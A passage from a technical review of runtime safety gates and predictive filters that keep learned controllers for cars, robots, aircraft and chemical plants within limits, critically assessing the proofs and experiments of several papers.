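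Didier and colleagues simulated a miniature car on a straight road after a slippery patch had destabilised it, with a permitted sideways offset of 0.1 metres. They tested three settings, which required the cost to fall by the full stage cost, required it to fall by only 1% of the stage cost, or required no decrease. The car stayed within its limits in all three cases. It also became stable when either decrease was required, and the 1% requirement led to fewer interventions but slower convergence than the full one.

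Two details weaken the guarantee for this car. The filter used a linear model, and the set of disturbances covered the neglected nonlinear effects only approximately. The paper's equation for the terminal cost also omits the cost of the commands, so the shifted plan can have a higher cost than the proof allows. The simulation, however, used a standard optimal-control design that includes this cost.

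### Checking plans from an untrusted source

A gate can accept any valid plan, regardless of its source. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* builds a switching gate on this idea. The network proposes one command, and an unverified fallback controller extends it into a complete sequence. The gate then checks whether the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the plant stays within its limits under every permitted disturbance, both while it carries out the commands and while it repeats the last one forever.

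The gate replaces its stored sequence with the new one if the new one passes the check in time, and otherwise keeps the old one. In either case, it then sends the first command of the stored sequence and deletes that command from the store. The safety proof is a short induction. The gate starts with a permanently safe sequence, replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence, and what remains after each command is still permanently safe. The fallback controller can therefore contain errors, whereas the original Simplex design requires a proof in advance that it is safe. The designer must instead supply the first safe sequence and trust the checking software and the model.

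A second theorem shows that the gate never intervenes if three conditions hold: the network's commands are always recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe continuation whenever there is one, and the gate recognises every permanently safe sequence. Real components do not fully meet these conditions, so some interventions will be unnecessary.

The definition of permanent safety is too strict for the running example. No constant command can hold an unstable plant in place, since the smallest disturbance makes the state drift away, so no sequence would pass. For such plants, the paper suggests ending the sequence in a region where a locally stable controller takes over, which is again the terminal set.

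The theorems guarantee safety but not stability, because the gate can keep accepting new sequences that postpone the recovery, as the plain predictive filter does. But the proof by Didier and colleagues holds for any valid plan, so a designer could add their cost test to the check and get stability with plans from an untrusted source.

### Robots and aircraft

In the first experiment, simulated robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers optimised plans online, and the team made them unreliable by limiting the number of solver iterations. With seven robots, the fallback controller produced a plan with crossing paths at step 11. The gate rejected it and used the stored sequence to steer the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the gate rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its destination, and the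 smallest separation was 1.724 units.

The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft that flew towards each other from the edge of a circle. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks compress a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu itself had mostly been analysed for two aircraft. The gate required a separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres).

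| Aircraft | Closest distance without the gate | Closest distance with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but forced unnecessarily wide detours. The gate allowed a more direct route. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

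These results are impressive for a system with 240 state variables, but the check simulated each aircraft plan only once, without any disturbance. A real aircraft would deviate from the predicted path by more than the half-foot margin. For the robots, the team also computed all reachable positions under uncertainty. For seven robots with 28 state variables, this took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances.

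The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft on a single processor core would take about 16 seconds, but the gate chose a new command every two seconds. The gate would remain safe because it has a stored plan, but new plans would usually arrive too late. Running the aircraft simulations in parallel would cut the time to about one second.

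### Letting the cost rise for a while

A cost that must fall at every step can rule out useful detours. Saccani, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, therefore let the cost rise while the network's proposals are large. Their filter uses the constraint

J ≤ J*(k−1) − (1 − r)·ℓ(k−1),

where r depends on the size of the proposal. For small proposals r is below 1 and the cost must fall. For large ones r can exceed 1. In their experiment it could reach 10, so a plan with cost 10 and first stage cost 2 could be followed by one with cost 28.

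Recursive feasibility still holds, because a looser bound cannot exclude the shifted plan. The proof of convergence now needs to assume that the squares of the network's proposals have a finite sum. Saccani and colleagues ensure this by multiplying the network's output by a signal that fades over time. A network that always sends +1 violates the assumption, and the filter then guarantees only that the plant satisfies its constraints.

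Their proof needs only a weaker condition, that the normal decrease applies at every step after some point. A gate could enforce this for any network, whatever the size of its proposals, by allowing the cost to rise for a fixed total number of steps and then requiring the normal decrease.

In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to reach its upright position while an obstacle moved through its path. With the flexible bound, the pendulum moved out of the way and returned, whereas a filter with a fixed rate of decrease steered it into the obstacle. The comparison is not quite even, because the fixed-rate filter received a constant command of zero instead of a trained network's commands. Avoiding the obstacle was also part of the network's training objective but not one of the filter's constraints, so the filter did not guarantee it. The theory assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

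### How long the calculations take

A filter's planning time is part of the delay between measurement and action. Neither Milios and colleagues nor Saccani and colleagues report how long planning takes, although it must finish within their control periods of 20 and 50 milliseconds.

Some designs avoid searching for a complete plan. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) simulates a fixed backup controller from the current state and calculates how changing the present command would alter the safety margins along that path. It then optimises only the present command, and the backup controller's own command always meets the constraints. The paper cites earlier robotics work in which filters of this type needed only milliseconds. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) similarly limits the work of verifying learned certificates by checking them during operation over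 a short lookahead horizon, without preprocessing.

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) replace the optimisation with a neural network structured as ten solver iterations. They train its constraints by trial and error instead of deriving them from a model. For a cart with a pole, this reduced the number of arithmetic operations per step from 2.17 million to about 60,000. On a processor that performs a billion operations per second, the time per step would fall from 2.2 to 0.06 milliseconds. For a system of four water tanks, the number of operations fell by a factor of about 120.

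In 100 simulated runs per setting, the learned filter never violated a constraint, but the conventional one failed under the strongest noise because its solver found no valid plan. The noise affected only the proposals, and one of the plants where the conventional filter failed was a simple linear system. A predictive filter with an exact model and an invariant terminal set has a valid plan for every proposal, so the conventional filter probably lacked a suitable terminal set. Yin and colleagues also derive a test that would certify their filter for every proposal, but the test requires a linear model of the plant and assumes that the solver has converged, which ten iterations do not ensure. Their filter only enforces constraints, so passing the test would not prove that the plant returns to its target.

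## Proving boundedness under random noise or with an unknown plant

The proofs in the previous sections need a limit on the disturbance, such as the 0.1 in the running example. Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, which has no such limit. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the state x in every control period, and the goal is to keep |x| ≤ 4. With any controller, the state leaves this interval in any given step with a probability of at least 0.00006. The chance that it stays inside for 100,000 steps is below 0.2%, and it is certain to leave eventually. The same argument applies to every bounded set, so no bounded set is invariant under Gaussian noise.

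A designer can still pick a limit and accept a small risk that the noise exceeds it. If the gate samples the plant 20 times per second and the limit is seven standard deviations, the noise has a 99.8% chance of staying within the limit for a year, and the earlier proofs hold for as long as it does. This figure depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tails, where there is hardly any data. Noise from another distribution with the same variance and average fourth power could exceed seven standard deviations about once a minute.

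The designer can instead bound the expected value of V, written E[V], rather than the state itself. E[V] is the average of V over all possible noise sequences. If E[V] is at most 2 at every step, then at any given step the probability that V exceeds 200 is at most 1%. This bound still allows V to exceed 200 at some point, and over a long enough run it probably will.

### A threshold on the size of the state

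Lu and Mo prove a bound of this kind for linear plants,

x_(k+1) = A·x_k + B·u_k + w_k,

where w_k is Gaussian noise, independent from one step to the next. The learned controller is u = K₁x and the fallback controller is u = K₀x. Their gate uses K₁ as long as |x| is below a threshold M. Once |x| reaches M, the gate uses K₀ for t steps and then compares |x| with M again.

This rule doesn't use A or B, so the gate can run on an unknown plant as long as K₀ stabilises it. If engineers know that the plant is stable on its own, K₀ = 0 is enough. Otherwise, they can use an adaptive procedure to find a stabilising gain from data.

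### Why the expected value of V stays bounded

The proof uses a Lyapunov function for the fallback loop, V = xᵀP₀x. Without noise, the fallback controller multiplies V by at most ρ₀ < 1 in each step. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the current state, so it adds a constant s to the expected value of V in each step, whichever controller is active.

If the fallback controller is active, the expected value of V at the next step is at most ρ₀V + s.

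The learned controller is active only when |x| is below M. Let a be the largest factor by which one noise-free step can lengthen the state under either gain, and let p be the largest eigenvalue of P₀. The next state then has length at most aM before noise is added, so its expected V is at most a²M²p + s, even if K₁ destabilises the plant.

In both cases,

E[V_(k+1)] ≤ ρ₀·E[V_k] + a²M²p + s.

Starting from x = 0 and adding up the geometric series gives

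E[V_k] ≤ (a²M²p + s)/(1 − ρ₀) at every step k.

The average running cost, a weighted sum of the squares of the state and the command, is then also finite. Without the gate, a destabilising gain makes it infinite. The bound does not depend on the fallback time t, so it holds even for t = 1.

The result is a form of boundedness, not convergence, because a destabilising gain can repeatedly drive the state up to M, as the constant command did in the running example.

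### How the bound depends on the learned gain

The factor a contains K₁, so the bound grows with the learned gain. Suppose the running example has a control period of 0.05 seconds, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per step, and no actuator limits. The fallback command −2x then multiplies the state by 0.949 in each step, so ρ₀ is 0.90 for V = x². With M = 0.5, the root-mean-square distance from the target is at most 1.83 for a learned gain of +2 and at most 17.9 for a gain of +200.

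Some of this growth is real, since a gain of +200 can throw the state from just below 0.5 to 5.65 in a single step, before the gate can react. The bound on the running cost grows even faster, as the fourth power of K₁ for large gains, because the running cost also includes the learned controller's commands.

Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, remove this dependence by changing the gate's test. The gate now compares the two commands and switches to the fallback controller for t steps when

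|(K₁ − K₀)x| ≥ M.

Any learned command that passes differs from the fallback command by less than M. The proof can therefore treat the loop as if the fallback controller were always active and the difference were one more disturbance, with a known limit. The resulting bound is

E[V_k] ≤ 4(1 + ρ₀)(M²b²p + s)/(1 − ρ₀)²,

where b is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a command. K₁ no longer appears. The table compares the two tests in the running example, with M = 0.5 for the threshold on the state and M = 1 for the threshold on the difference between the commands.

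| Learned gain | Bound on root-mean-square distance, state test | State at which the command test trips | Bound on root-mean-square distance, command test |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.83 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| +20 | 3.28 | 0.045 | 1.42 |
| +200 | 17.9 | 0.005 | 1.42 |

The command test keeps the bound constant by tripping earlier when the learned gain is further from the fallback gain. With a learned gain of +200, it trips at 0.005, which is one standard deviation of the noise, so the learned controller hardly ever acts.

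### Which assumptions the proofs need

Lu and Mo state both results for linear learned controllers, which would exclude most neural networks, but neither proof requires linearity. The proof for the command test uses only the fact that the learned command is within M of the fallback command, so it applies unchanged to any network. The proof for the state test needs a limit on how far the plant's state can move in one step, which the gate can enforce by clipping the learned command. In the running example, clipping it to between −1 and 1 gives a bound of 1.83 for every network.

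The assumptions about the fallback controller are harder to drop. The controller must reduce V by a fixed factor from every state, because the noise can push the plant into any state. For an unstable plant, this requires actuators without limits. In the running example with its original limits, Gaussian noise is certain to push the state out of the recoverable region eventually, and the expected value of V grows without bound. The examples in both papers avoid this problem by using plants that are stable on their own, with K₀ = 0. For an unstable plant with limited actuators, the designer can only bound the probability of failure over a given operating time.

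The plant must also be linear, because otherwise a fallback gain that works near the target may fail far from it. The gate must measure the full state. If it measures position but not velocity, the velocity can become very large while the measurement is still below M, so the learned controller stays active in states where the proof requires it to be off.

A finite bound is also less informative if the plant is unknown, because the formula for the bound contains A, B and the size of the noise. An operator who does not know these can prove that a bound exists but cannot calculate it.

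### How long to stay in the fallback mode

Although the fallback time t does not affect the bound, it can decide whether the plant settles down. Lu and Mo show this on a plant with two state variables,

p_(k+1) = 0.8p_k + q_k and q_(k+1) = 0.8q_k + u_k,

plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each variable. The learned controller estimated the plant from its own noisy data and updated its gain at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the run they show, it learned a destabilising gain, and without a gate the state grew exponentially.

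With M = 10 and t = 1, the gate stopped the growth, but the state kept oscillating around the threshold. With t = 30, a single fallback phase brought the state down, and it stayed down because the learned gain had improved in the meantime.

One step is too short because of how the plant moves on its own. The fallback here applies no control, and although the plant is stable, q feeds into p before q fades. In the worst case, the state more than doubles within four steps and takes 13 steps to become smaller than it was at the start. After 30 steps, less than 5% of the original distance remains, apart from new noise.

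### What the gate costs a good controller

A gate also intervenes against a good controller whenever the noise alone carries the state to the threshold. Lu and Mo calculate how much this raises the average running cost. They assume that K₁ stabilises the plant and that t is long enough for a single Lyapunov function to fall both in one step of K₁ and over a whole fallback phase of t steps. The extra cost is then at most a constant times

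t^(1/4)·exp(−cM²),

where c depends on the plant and the gains.

The exponential comes from the Gaussian tails. The probability that the fallback controller is active at a given step is at most proportional to t·exp(−4cM²), because the state must have reached the threshold within the last t steps. Interventions happen just when the state is large, so the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to turn this probability into a cost. This leaves the fourth root of the probability.

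The designer thus faces a trade-off in choosing the threshold M. When the noise is small, doubling M roughly quadruples the bound on E[V] for a bad controller. For a good controller, it raises the exponential factor to the fourth power, so a factor of 1/10 becomes 1/10,000. A moderately high threshold therefore hardly hinders a good controller and weakens the protection against a bad one only gradually.

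However, the formula is of little use for choosing M. Suppose the common Lyapunov function shrinks by 10% per step and has circular level curves, which is the most favourable shape. If M is measured in standard deviations of the state under the fallback controller, c is about 1/24,000, and the exponential factor does not fall below 1/e until M exceeds 150. A Gaussian state almost never exceeds six or seven standard deviations, so the actual performance loss disappears at much lower thresholds. Designers have to find a suitable M by simulation.

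Lu and Mo's follow-up paper also relaxes the assumption about the noise. The bound on E[V] needs only independent noise with mean zero and finite variance. The performance result also needs a finite fourth moment. Without Gaussian tails, the bound on the extra cost scales as t^(1/4)/M, so doubling the threshold M only halves the bound, whereas with Gaussian tails it would nearly eliminate it.

### The chemical plant simulations

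Both papers test their gates on a simplified model of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark based on a chemical plant. The model has eight state variables and four inputs, and it is stable on its own, so K₀ = 0.

In the test of the state threshold, the controller learned while the plant was running, and M and t grew as the logarithm of the number of steps. The learned gain was destabilising at first but later improved, and the extra cost of the gate fell towards zero faster than a power law. Lu and Mo estimated the cost from 1,000 runs of 100 steps each. Any run of 100 steps has a finite cost, so the conclusion that the long-run cost stays finite under a bad gain rests on the theorem and cannot be confirmed by the simulation.

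The theorem requires a fixed M, though. If M grows forever and the learned gain never becomes stabilising, the state keeps growing with the threshold. The growth is slow, since the logarithm rises only from 13.8 after a million steps to 20.7 after a billion, but no single bound holds for all time. The growing schedule is suitable for a learner that converges to a good gain, not for an arbitrary network.

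For the command test, Lu and Mo added 0.33 to every entry of the optimal gain, which made the state grow by about 1% per step in the long run. With M = 1 and t = 10, the gate kept the state from growing exponentially. They then used the optimal gain and raised M from 0.4 to 3.1, with 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps at each value. As M rose, the extra cost fell faster than a power law, as the theorem predicts for Gaussian noise.

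### Learning the plant while controlling it

If the plant is unknown, the learned controller has to improve while it runs, and researchers usually measure its performance by its regret, the total extra cost compared with a benchmark controller that knows more in advance. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average extra cost per step tends to zero.

*Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (Lu and Mo, 2023) uses a similar gate, called a circuit breaker, for a linear plant with a quadratic cost. With probability 1, the regret grows no faster than about √T, and the circuit breaker trips only finitely many times. The gate therefore protects the plant while the estimates are poor and has no lasting effect on the cost.

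*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, by Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), deals with a plant that changes between several unknown linear modes. Their example is a patient who receives one treatment after another and responds differently to each. Someone outside the algorithm sets the order of the modes and reveals only the next one. The algorithm chooses the feedback gain and calculates from the data how long to wait before the switch (the dwell time).

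Each mode has a known stabilising fallback gain. The algorithm replaces it with a learned gain only if it has enough data on that mode. At the setting with the best regret bound, the test is

n + c ≥ (ln(2dT/δ))⁴,

where n is the number of steps spent in the mode so far, T the total number of steps, d the number of state variables, δ the accepted probability of error and c a constant. For one state variable, a million steps and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 133,000. It grows so slowly that the number of fallback phases is at most proportional to the fourth power of a logarithm.

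The constant c undermines this test. By the paper's formulas, c exceeds 10²⁴ even for a plant with one state variable and coefficients of about 1, so the test succeeds at the first step and the fallback gain is never used. The same formulas require the initial model to be accurate to about 10⁻¹¹, so the safety guarantee in effect comes from an almost perfect starting model instead of from the data. Tighter constants might fix this, but the published theorem does not justify using the test on a plant that is really unknown.

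The regret bound has a weakness too. Apart from logarithms, it is

m^(1/4)·S^(3/4) + S_bad,

where m is the number of modes, S the number of switches and S_bad the number of "malignant" switches, which are those to a mode that is not uniformly cheaper to control. Chekan and colleagues describe the dependence on S as sublinear. But costs cannot keep falling from one mode to the next forever. If no two modes have the same optimal cost function, at least one of any m successive switches is malignant, so for a fixed number of modes the bound grows in proportion to S.

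Their method uses a learned gain only after certifying that the gain is stabilising with high probability, and the theorem does not cover the cases where the certificate is wrong. Lu and Mo designed their gate for those cases. An engineer could add this gate as a backup to a certified gain, so that a wrong certificate would worsen performance without destroying the plant.

Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, allow destabilising controllers. Their algorithm controls an unknown plant by choosing from a finite list of candidates, of which only one has to be stabilising, and nobody needs to know which. They prove sublinear regret and finite-gain stability. Finite-gain stability means that the state stays within a fixed multiple of the disturbance, apart from the effect of the starting point. That multiple can be large, because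 the algorithm may have to run a bad candidate for some time before detecting that it is bad. They tested the algorithm only in simulated quadrotor flights.

### Switching among controllers that are all stable

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, by Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), instead assumes that the plant is known, though it may be nonlinear, that the disturbance has a known limit, and that every candidate controller is stabilising. They leave out destabilising candidates because engineers who know the plant can exclude them in advance. The algorithm has to learn which candidate is cheapest when costs, such as electricity prices, change unpredictably.

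After each step, the algorithm works out the disturbance from the plant's motion and calculates the control cost each candidate would have incurred under it. It then gives each candidate a probability that shrinks exponentially with its total cost so far. Drawing a new candidate at every step could cause rapid switching, so the algorithm keeps the current one as often as the probabilities allow. With N candidates, the regret over T steps grows no faster than √(T·ln N).

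A separate filter keeps the state bounded by enforcing a dwell time of τ steps. If every candidate keeps the state within κρᵏ times its starting distance after k steps, apart from the disturbance, the filter needs

τ > ln κ/ln(1/ρ),

which is the discrete-time version of the dwell-time condition for returning control.

In Nakamura and colleagues' example, κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, so τ must be at least 7. Two of the four candidates are stable individually, but alternating between them at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps. They constructed a sequence of costs that rewards such switching. Without the filter, both the state and the regret became much larger over 300 runs. With ordinary costs, the filter made little difference.

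The guaranteed bound is loose at the shortest permitted dwell time. For disturbances of up to 0.2, it limits the size of the state to 289. Doubling the dwell time τ to 14 reduces the bound to 34, but the algorithm then takes longer to switch to a lower-cost controller.

The bound holds for any sequence of choices the filter receives, not just those this algorithm makes. A neural network could therefore choose among the candidates, however badly, and the state would stay bounded. But the bound does not hold if one of the candidates is itself an unverified network, which the filter would keep in control for τ steps.

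## Testing the assumptions on the real machine

A stability proof applies to a set of equations, so it covers a real machine only as far as the machine obeys them. The proofs for switching gates, filtering gates and predictive filters use different methods but share most of their assumptions. Engineers can test these assumptions one by one, before the machine runs and while it is running.

### The shared assumptions

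| Assumption | Evidence that supports it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of motion match the plant | Recorded runs, including full-strength commands and states near the edge of the recoverable region, in which the model predicts each next state within the allowed error | Prediction errors above the allowed error |
| Disturbances stay within their bound | A physical limit, such as a maximum wind speed for operation, and long records | V rises, or falls more slowly than guaranteed, under the fallback controller |
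| The gate knows the state | Comparison with an independent, more accurate sensor | Two sensors disagree, or the estimated state jumps |
| The actuators deliver what the controller commands | Full-strength tests before each run | The plant responds more weakly than the command implies |
| The gate acts within T seconds | Worst-case timing analysis of the software, and measured delays from sensor to actuator | A missed deadline |
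| The plant starts in the recoverable region | A check of V before the learned controller first gets control | V is at or above the trip level at the start |
| The gate and the fallback do not fail together with the learned controller | An analysis of everything they share, and tests that disable each shared part | One fault affects more than one of them |

An engineer cannot fully test the first two assumptions separately using data from the machine. In the running example, the engineer can log the residual x' − x − u, the part of the motion the model does not predict. Under the proof's assumptions, the residual stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If it leaves that range, at least one assumption is false, but the residual alone does not show whether the cause is a gust, a wrong equation, a bad sensor or a weak actuator.

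Small residuals are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they seem, because a good learned controller keeps the plant near its target with gentle commands. A year of logs may contain almost no data from the edge of the recoverable region, where the proof depends on the model being accurate. Engineers have to collect that data deliberately.

### Three errors in the running example

Suppose the sensor reading differs from the true state by up to 0.05 and the gate needs 0.05 seconds to act. The fallback controller must then take over before the true state passes 0.802. Since the true state can be 0.05 further out than the reading, the gate has to trip at a reading of 0.752.

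The fallback controller uses the same reading. With a reading error e it commands −2(x + e), so near the target the plant follows

x' = −x − 2e + d.

The sensor error contributes up to 0.1 and the disturbance another 0.1, so the state ends up within 0.2 of the target instead of 0.1. The return threshold may also have to change. If e stays at −0.05 and d at +0.1, the state settles at 0.2 and the reading at 0.15, so a gate that returns control only at readings below 0.15 might never return it.

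Now suppose the sensor is perfect, but the actuator can deliver only 0.8 in either direction. For large positive x the worst case becomes x' = x − 0.8 + 0.1, and the recoverable region shrinks from |x| < 0.9 to |x| < 0.7. A gate that still trips at 0.802 acts only after the state has left this region. Even without a disturbance, the network can push the state from 0.802 to 0.884 before the fallback controller takes over, and a correction of 0.8 is then too weak to stop the state from growing. The correct trip level for the weakened actuator is 0.622.

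This fault is hard to notice in normal operation. The actuator carries out every command up to 0.8 correctly, so the residual looks normal until a controller commands more than that. The fallback controller does so only when |x| is above 0.4. When it commands −1, the residual lies between 0.1 and 0.3, but the plant may already be beyond recovery. A short full-strength test before the run would reveal the fault while the plant is still safe.

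In the third case, the plant is slightly more unstable than the model, with x' = 1.2x + u + d. The model's x' is off by only 0.02 at x = 0.1, which is well within the disturbance, but by 0.14 at x = 0.7, which is more than the largest disturbance. The recoverable region shrinks to 0.75, and the gate must trip at 0.653.

| Condition | Recoverable region | Highest trip level for T = 0.05 s | Final distance from the target |
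|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.9 | 0.802 | 0.1 |
| Sensor error of up to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.752 | 0.2 |
| Actuator limited to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.622 | 0.1 |
| Growth rate of 1.2 instead of 1 | 0.75 | 0.653 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.583 | 0.456 | 0.25 |

None of the three errors is large, but a gate that allows for all of them has to intervene at little more than half the distance the original model permits.

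### The certificate for a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their robot's switching gate first on the model equations behind its certificate, then in a more realistic simulator and finally on hardware. The robot is meant to deliver parcels along pavements and must stay within 1 metre of its path. It has two driven wheels and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The model's two state variables are the sideways distance from the path and the heading error. The model assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed and turning rate instantly and that the wheels do not slip.

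The fallback controller uses regulated pure pursuit, a standard method that steers along an arc towards a point further along the path and slows down in tight curves. To certify this controller, the team first used contraction analysis to find an ellipse around the target state in which it converges for every permitted path curvature. They then extended this region with reachability analysis. The software divided the state space into cells and accepted a cell if the robot, starting anywhere in it, would stay within 1 metre of the path and enter the ellipse within 3.5 seconds.

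How well the robot recovers depends on how sharply the path bends and in which direction. The team therefore repeated the second stage for many narrow ranges of curvature. While the robot drives, the gate estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the cells that are recoverable for every curvature the robot may meet during a recovery. These cells form a larger region than the cells recoverable for all curvatures, but the region is valid only if the estimate is right.

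Jäger and colleagues tried 24 settings of the controller and kept two. Certifying each setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The slower controller drives at 1 metre per second and can recover the robot from 752 cells, while the faster one drives at 1.5 metres per second and can recover it from 664. The gate passes a command if the predicted state is recoverable under at least one of the two. During a recovery, the gate may switch to the other fallback controller if it recovers faster and its certificate covers the predicted state. Because the gate only switches to one that recovers faster, it cannot switch back and forth within a recovery.

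### From matched equations to hardware

In the earlier reversed-steering simulations, the robot followed exactly the equations used for the certificate, and one of the fallback controllers stood in for the learned controller. The gate predicted one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, which was enough to keep the largest deviation at 0.982 metres.

Using two fallback controllers helped modestly. With both, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path when the gate took over, compared with 0.406 metres with only the slower controller and 0.392 metres with only the faster one. The learned controller could therefore use about 8% more of the space than it could with the better single fallback.

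The team then moved to Gazebo, a physics simulator, where they added wheel slip and gyroscope noise and limited satellite position fixes to one per second. With one-step prediction, the robot now strayed up to 3.28 metres from the path, so the team made the gate predict further ahead. On the real robot, they tested each setting on circles with radii of 5, 2 and 1.1 metres, injecting five to ten faults for each setting on each circle. The table pools the results for both fallback controllers and their combination. The Gazebo figures are for the 5-metre circle only.

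| Prediction | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation on hardware | Interventions on hardware | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

A gate that had passed 4,000 simulated runs without a violation let the real robot drift more than 11 metres off its path. The simulated runs tested the switching logic against the same equations as the certificate, so they could not reveal an error in those equations. The problem appeared in Gazebo, but less severely. On the 5-metre circle with one-step prediction, the slower fallback controller let the robot stray 6.4 metres on hardware, 3.3 times as far as in Gazebo.

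Letting the gate use both fallback controllers had widened the operating range in simulation. On hardware, all three violations at ten steps occurred with both controllers available, when the gate switched directly to the faster one. Either controller alone kept the robot within the limit at ten steps.

With fifteen steps, the gate had no violations in 70 interventions. This is encouraging but limited evidence. If the interventions were independent samples, this result would rule out only violation rates above about 4% per intervention, with 95% confidence. The interventions also covered only one kind of fault.

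Checking only the largest deviation against the 1-metre limit also misses a discrepancy in recovery time. In the matched simulations, no recovery took longer than 4.45 seconds. On the tightest circle, the faster fallback controller needed 12.7 seconds on average, even with the fifteen-step prediction. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in these runs, so it was safe, but it took far longer to return to the ellipse than the model implies. This delay bears directly on any claim that the robot returns to its path.

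### Why a longer prediction does not repair the proof

If the model is exact and the prediction covers one step, passing the test shows that the robot will still be recoverable when the gate makes its next decision. The fifteen-step test checks only the predicted state 0.75 seconds ahead, although the fallback controller may have to take over in an earlier state. In the experiments, a robot that was drifting outwards usually kept drifting, so an earlier state was easier to recover from than a later one. The certificate does not guarantee this for every command.

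Jäger and colleagues call the choice of horizon heuristic tuning. They propose including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline certificate so that the margin could be calculated. Until then, the number fifteen applies only to this robot on the surfaces and at the speeds tested.

The simulated and real gates also estimated curvature differently. In the matched simulations, the gate fitted a circle to the five waypoints on either side of the robot. In Gazebo and on hardware, it used thirty on either side because the shorter window reacted to noise and triggered unnecessary interventions. The longer window can underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend, and the gate then uses a region that is too large. The matched simulations therefore did not test the estimator that ran on the robot.

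### Computing time and the runs with a neural network

The gate's software ran well within the 50-millisecond control period. Over 81,749 decisions, or about 68 minutes of driving, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds. The average is low because the reachability analysis is done in advance and the gate only has to look up cells.

But the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and the team did not identify the reason. Decisions outside the test could take even longer, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis. The measured time also leaves out the sensor and motor delays, which count towards T. The processor was a 35-watt Intel Core i7, so the times may be longer on a smaller board.

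In the final test, the neural network trained on human driving drove an outdoor urban track three times, with both fallback controllers available and a twelve-step prediction. The largest deviations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 metres. The gate intervened about once per run, in the final sharp curve, for at most about a second. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track, which the team attributes to discontinuities there.

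The runs show that the gate rarely interferes with a reasonable network. They provide little evidence about how it handles a bad one, because the network never came close to exceeding the limit. The twelve-step setting was also new. The team chose it because ten steps had failed, but reported no fault-injection tests with it.

### Testing the claim of stability under arbitrary switching

Jäger and colleagues claim that the loop is stable under arbitrary switching, but they show that V = xᵀPx falls only under the fallback controller.

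The robot's equations show that V can rise in the learned mode. Suppose the robot is driving along a straight path with no sideways or heading error, so that V = 0. If the network commands the maximum turning rate of 6.5 radians per second, the heading is off by 0.325 radians, or 19 degrees, after one control period. V is then positive for every positive definite matrix P, so searching for a better P cannot fix the argument. The fault-injection runs show a larger rise in V, since each fault had to carry the robot from near the path to the edge of the recoverable region before the gate would act.

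The fallback modes don't share a single V either, because the certification procedure chooses a separate P for each fallback controller. A decrease in one function therefore does not imply a decrease in the other. This is harmless within one recovery, because the gate can switch between the two controllers at most once and the second controller's certificate covers the state at the switch.

The certificate supports the weaker claim that, if the model is exact, the robot stays within 1 metre of the path and the fallback controller returns it to the ellipse after each takeover. The printed algorithm needs a small correction to guarantee even this, because it sends the first learned command after a return without testing it. In one period, that command can turn the robot by 19 degrees and move it 7.5 centimetres. Having the gate test this command like all the others fixes the problem. To prove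 convergence as well, the designer would have to add a rule, such as the falling ceiling on V, that limits how often or how far the network can undo a recovery.

The team also varied the return threshold between 80% and 100% of the ellipse's limit and found no systematic effect on the deviations. This helps with tuning the gate, but it does not show that the switching is stable, because the network can still drive the robot outwards again at any of these thresholds.

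### Faults that reach the gate and the network together

In the running example, the gate never trips if the sensor sticks at zero, because zero is the reading for a plant at its target. If the network sends +1 and the disturbance pushes the same way, the state leaves the recoverable region within 0.6 seconds. Even if the gate did switch, the fallback controller would use the same reading and send a command of zero.

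Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components meant to back each other up. Even a small share of such faults matters. Suppose a network misbehaves in one operating hour out of 1,000 and its gate fails in one out of 100,000. If these failures are independent, both occur in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 1% of the gate's failures have a cause that also makes the network misbehave, both occur together about eleven times as often.

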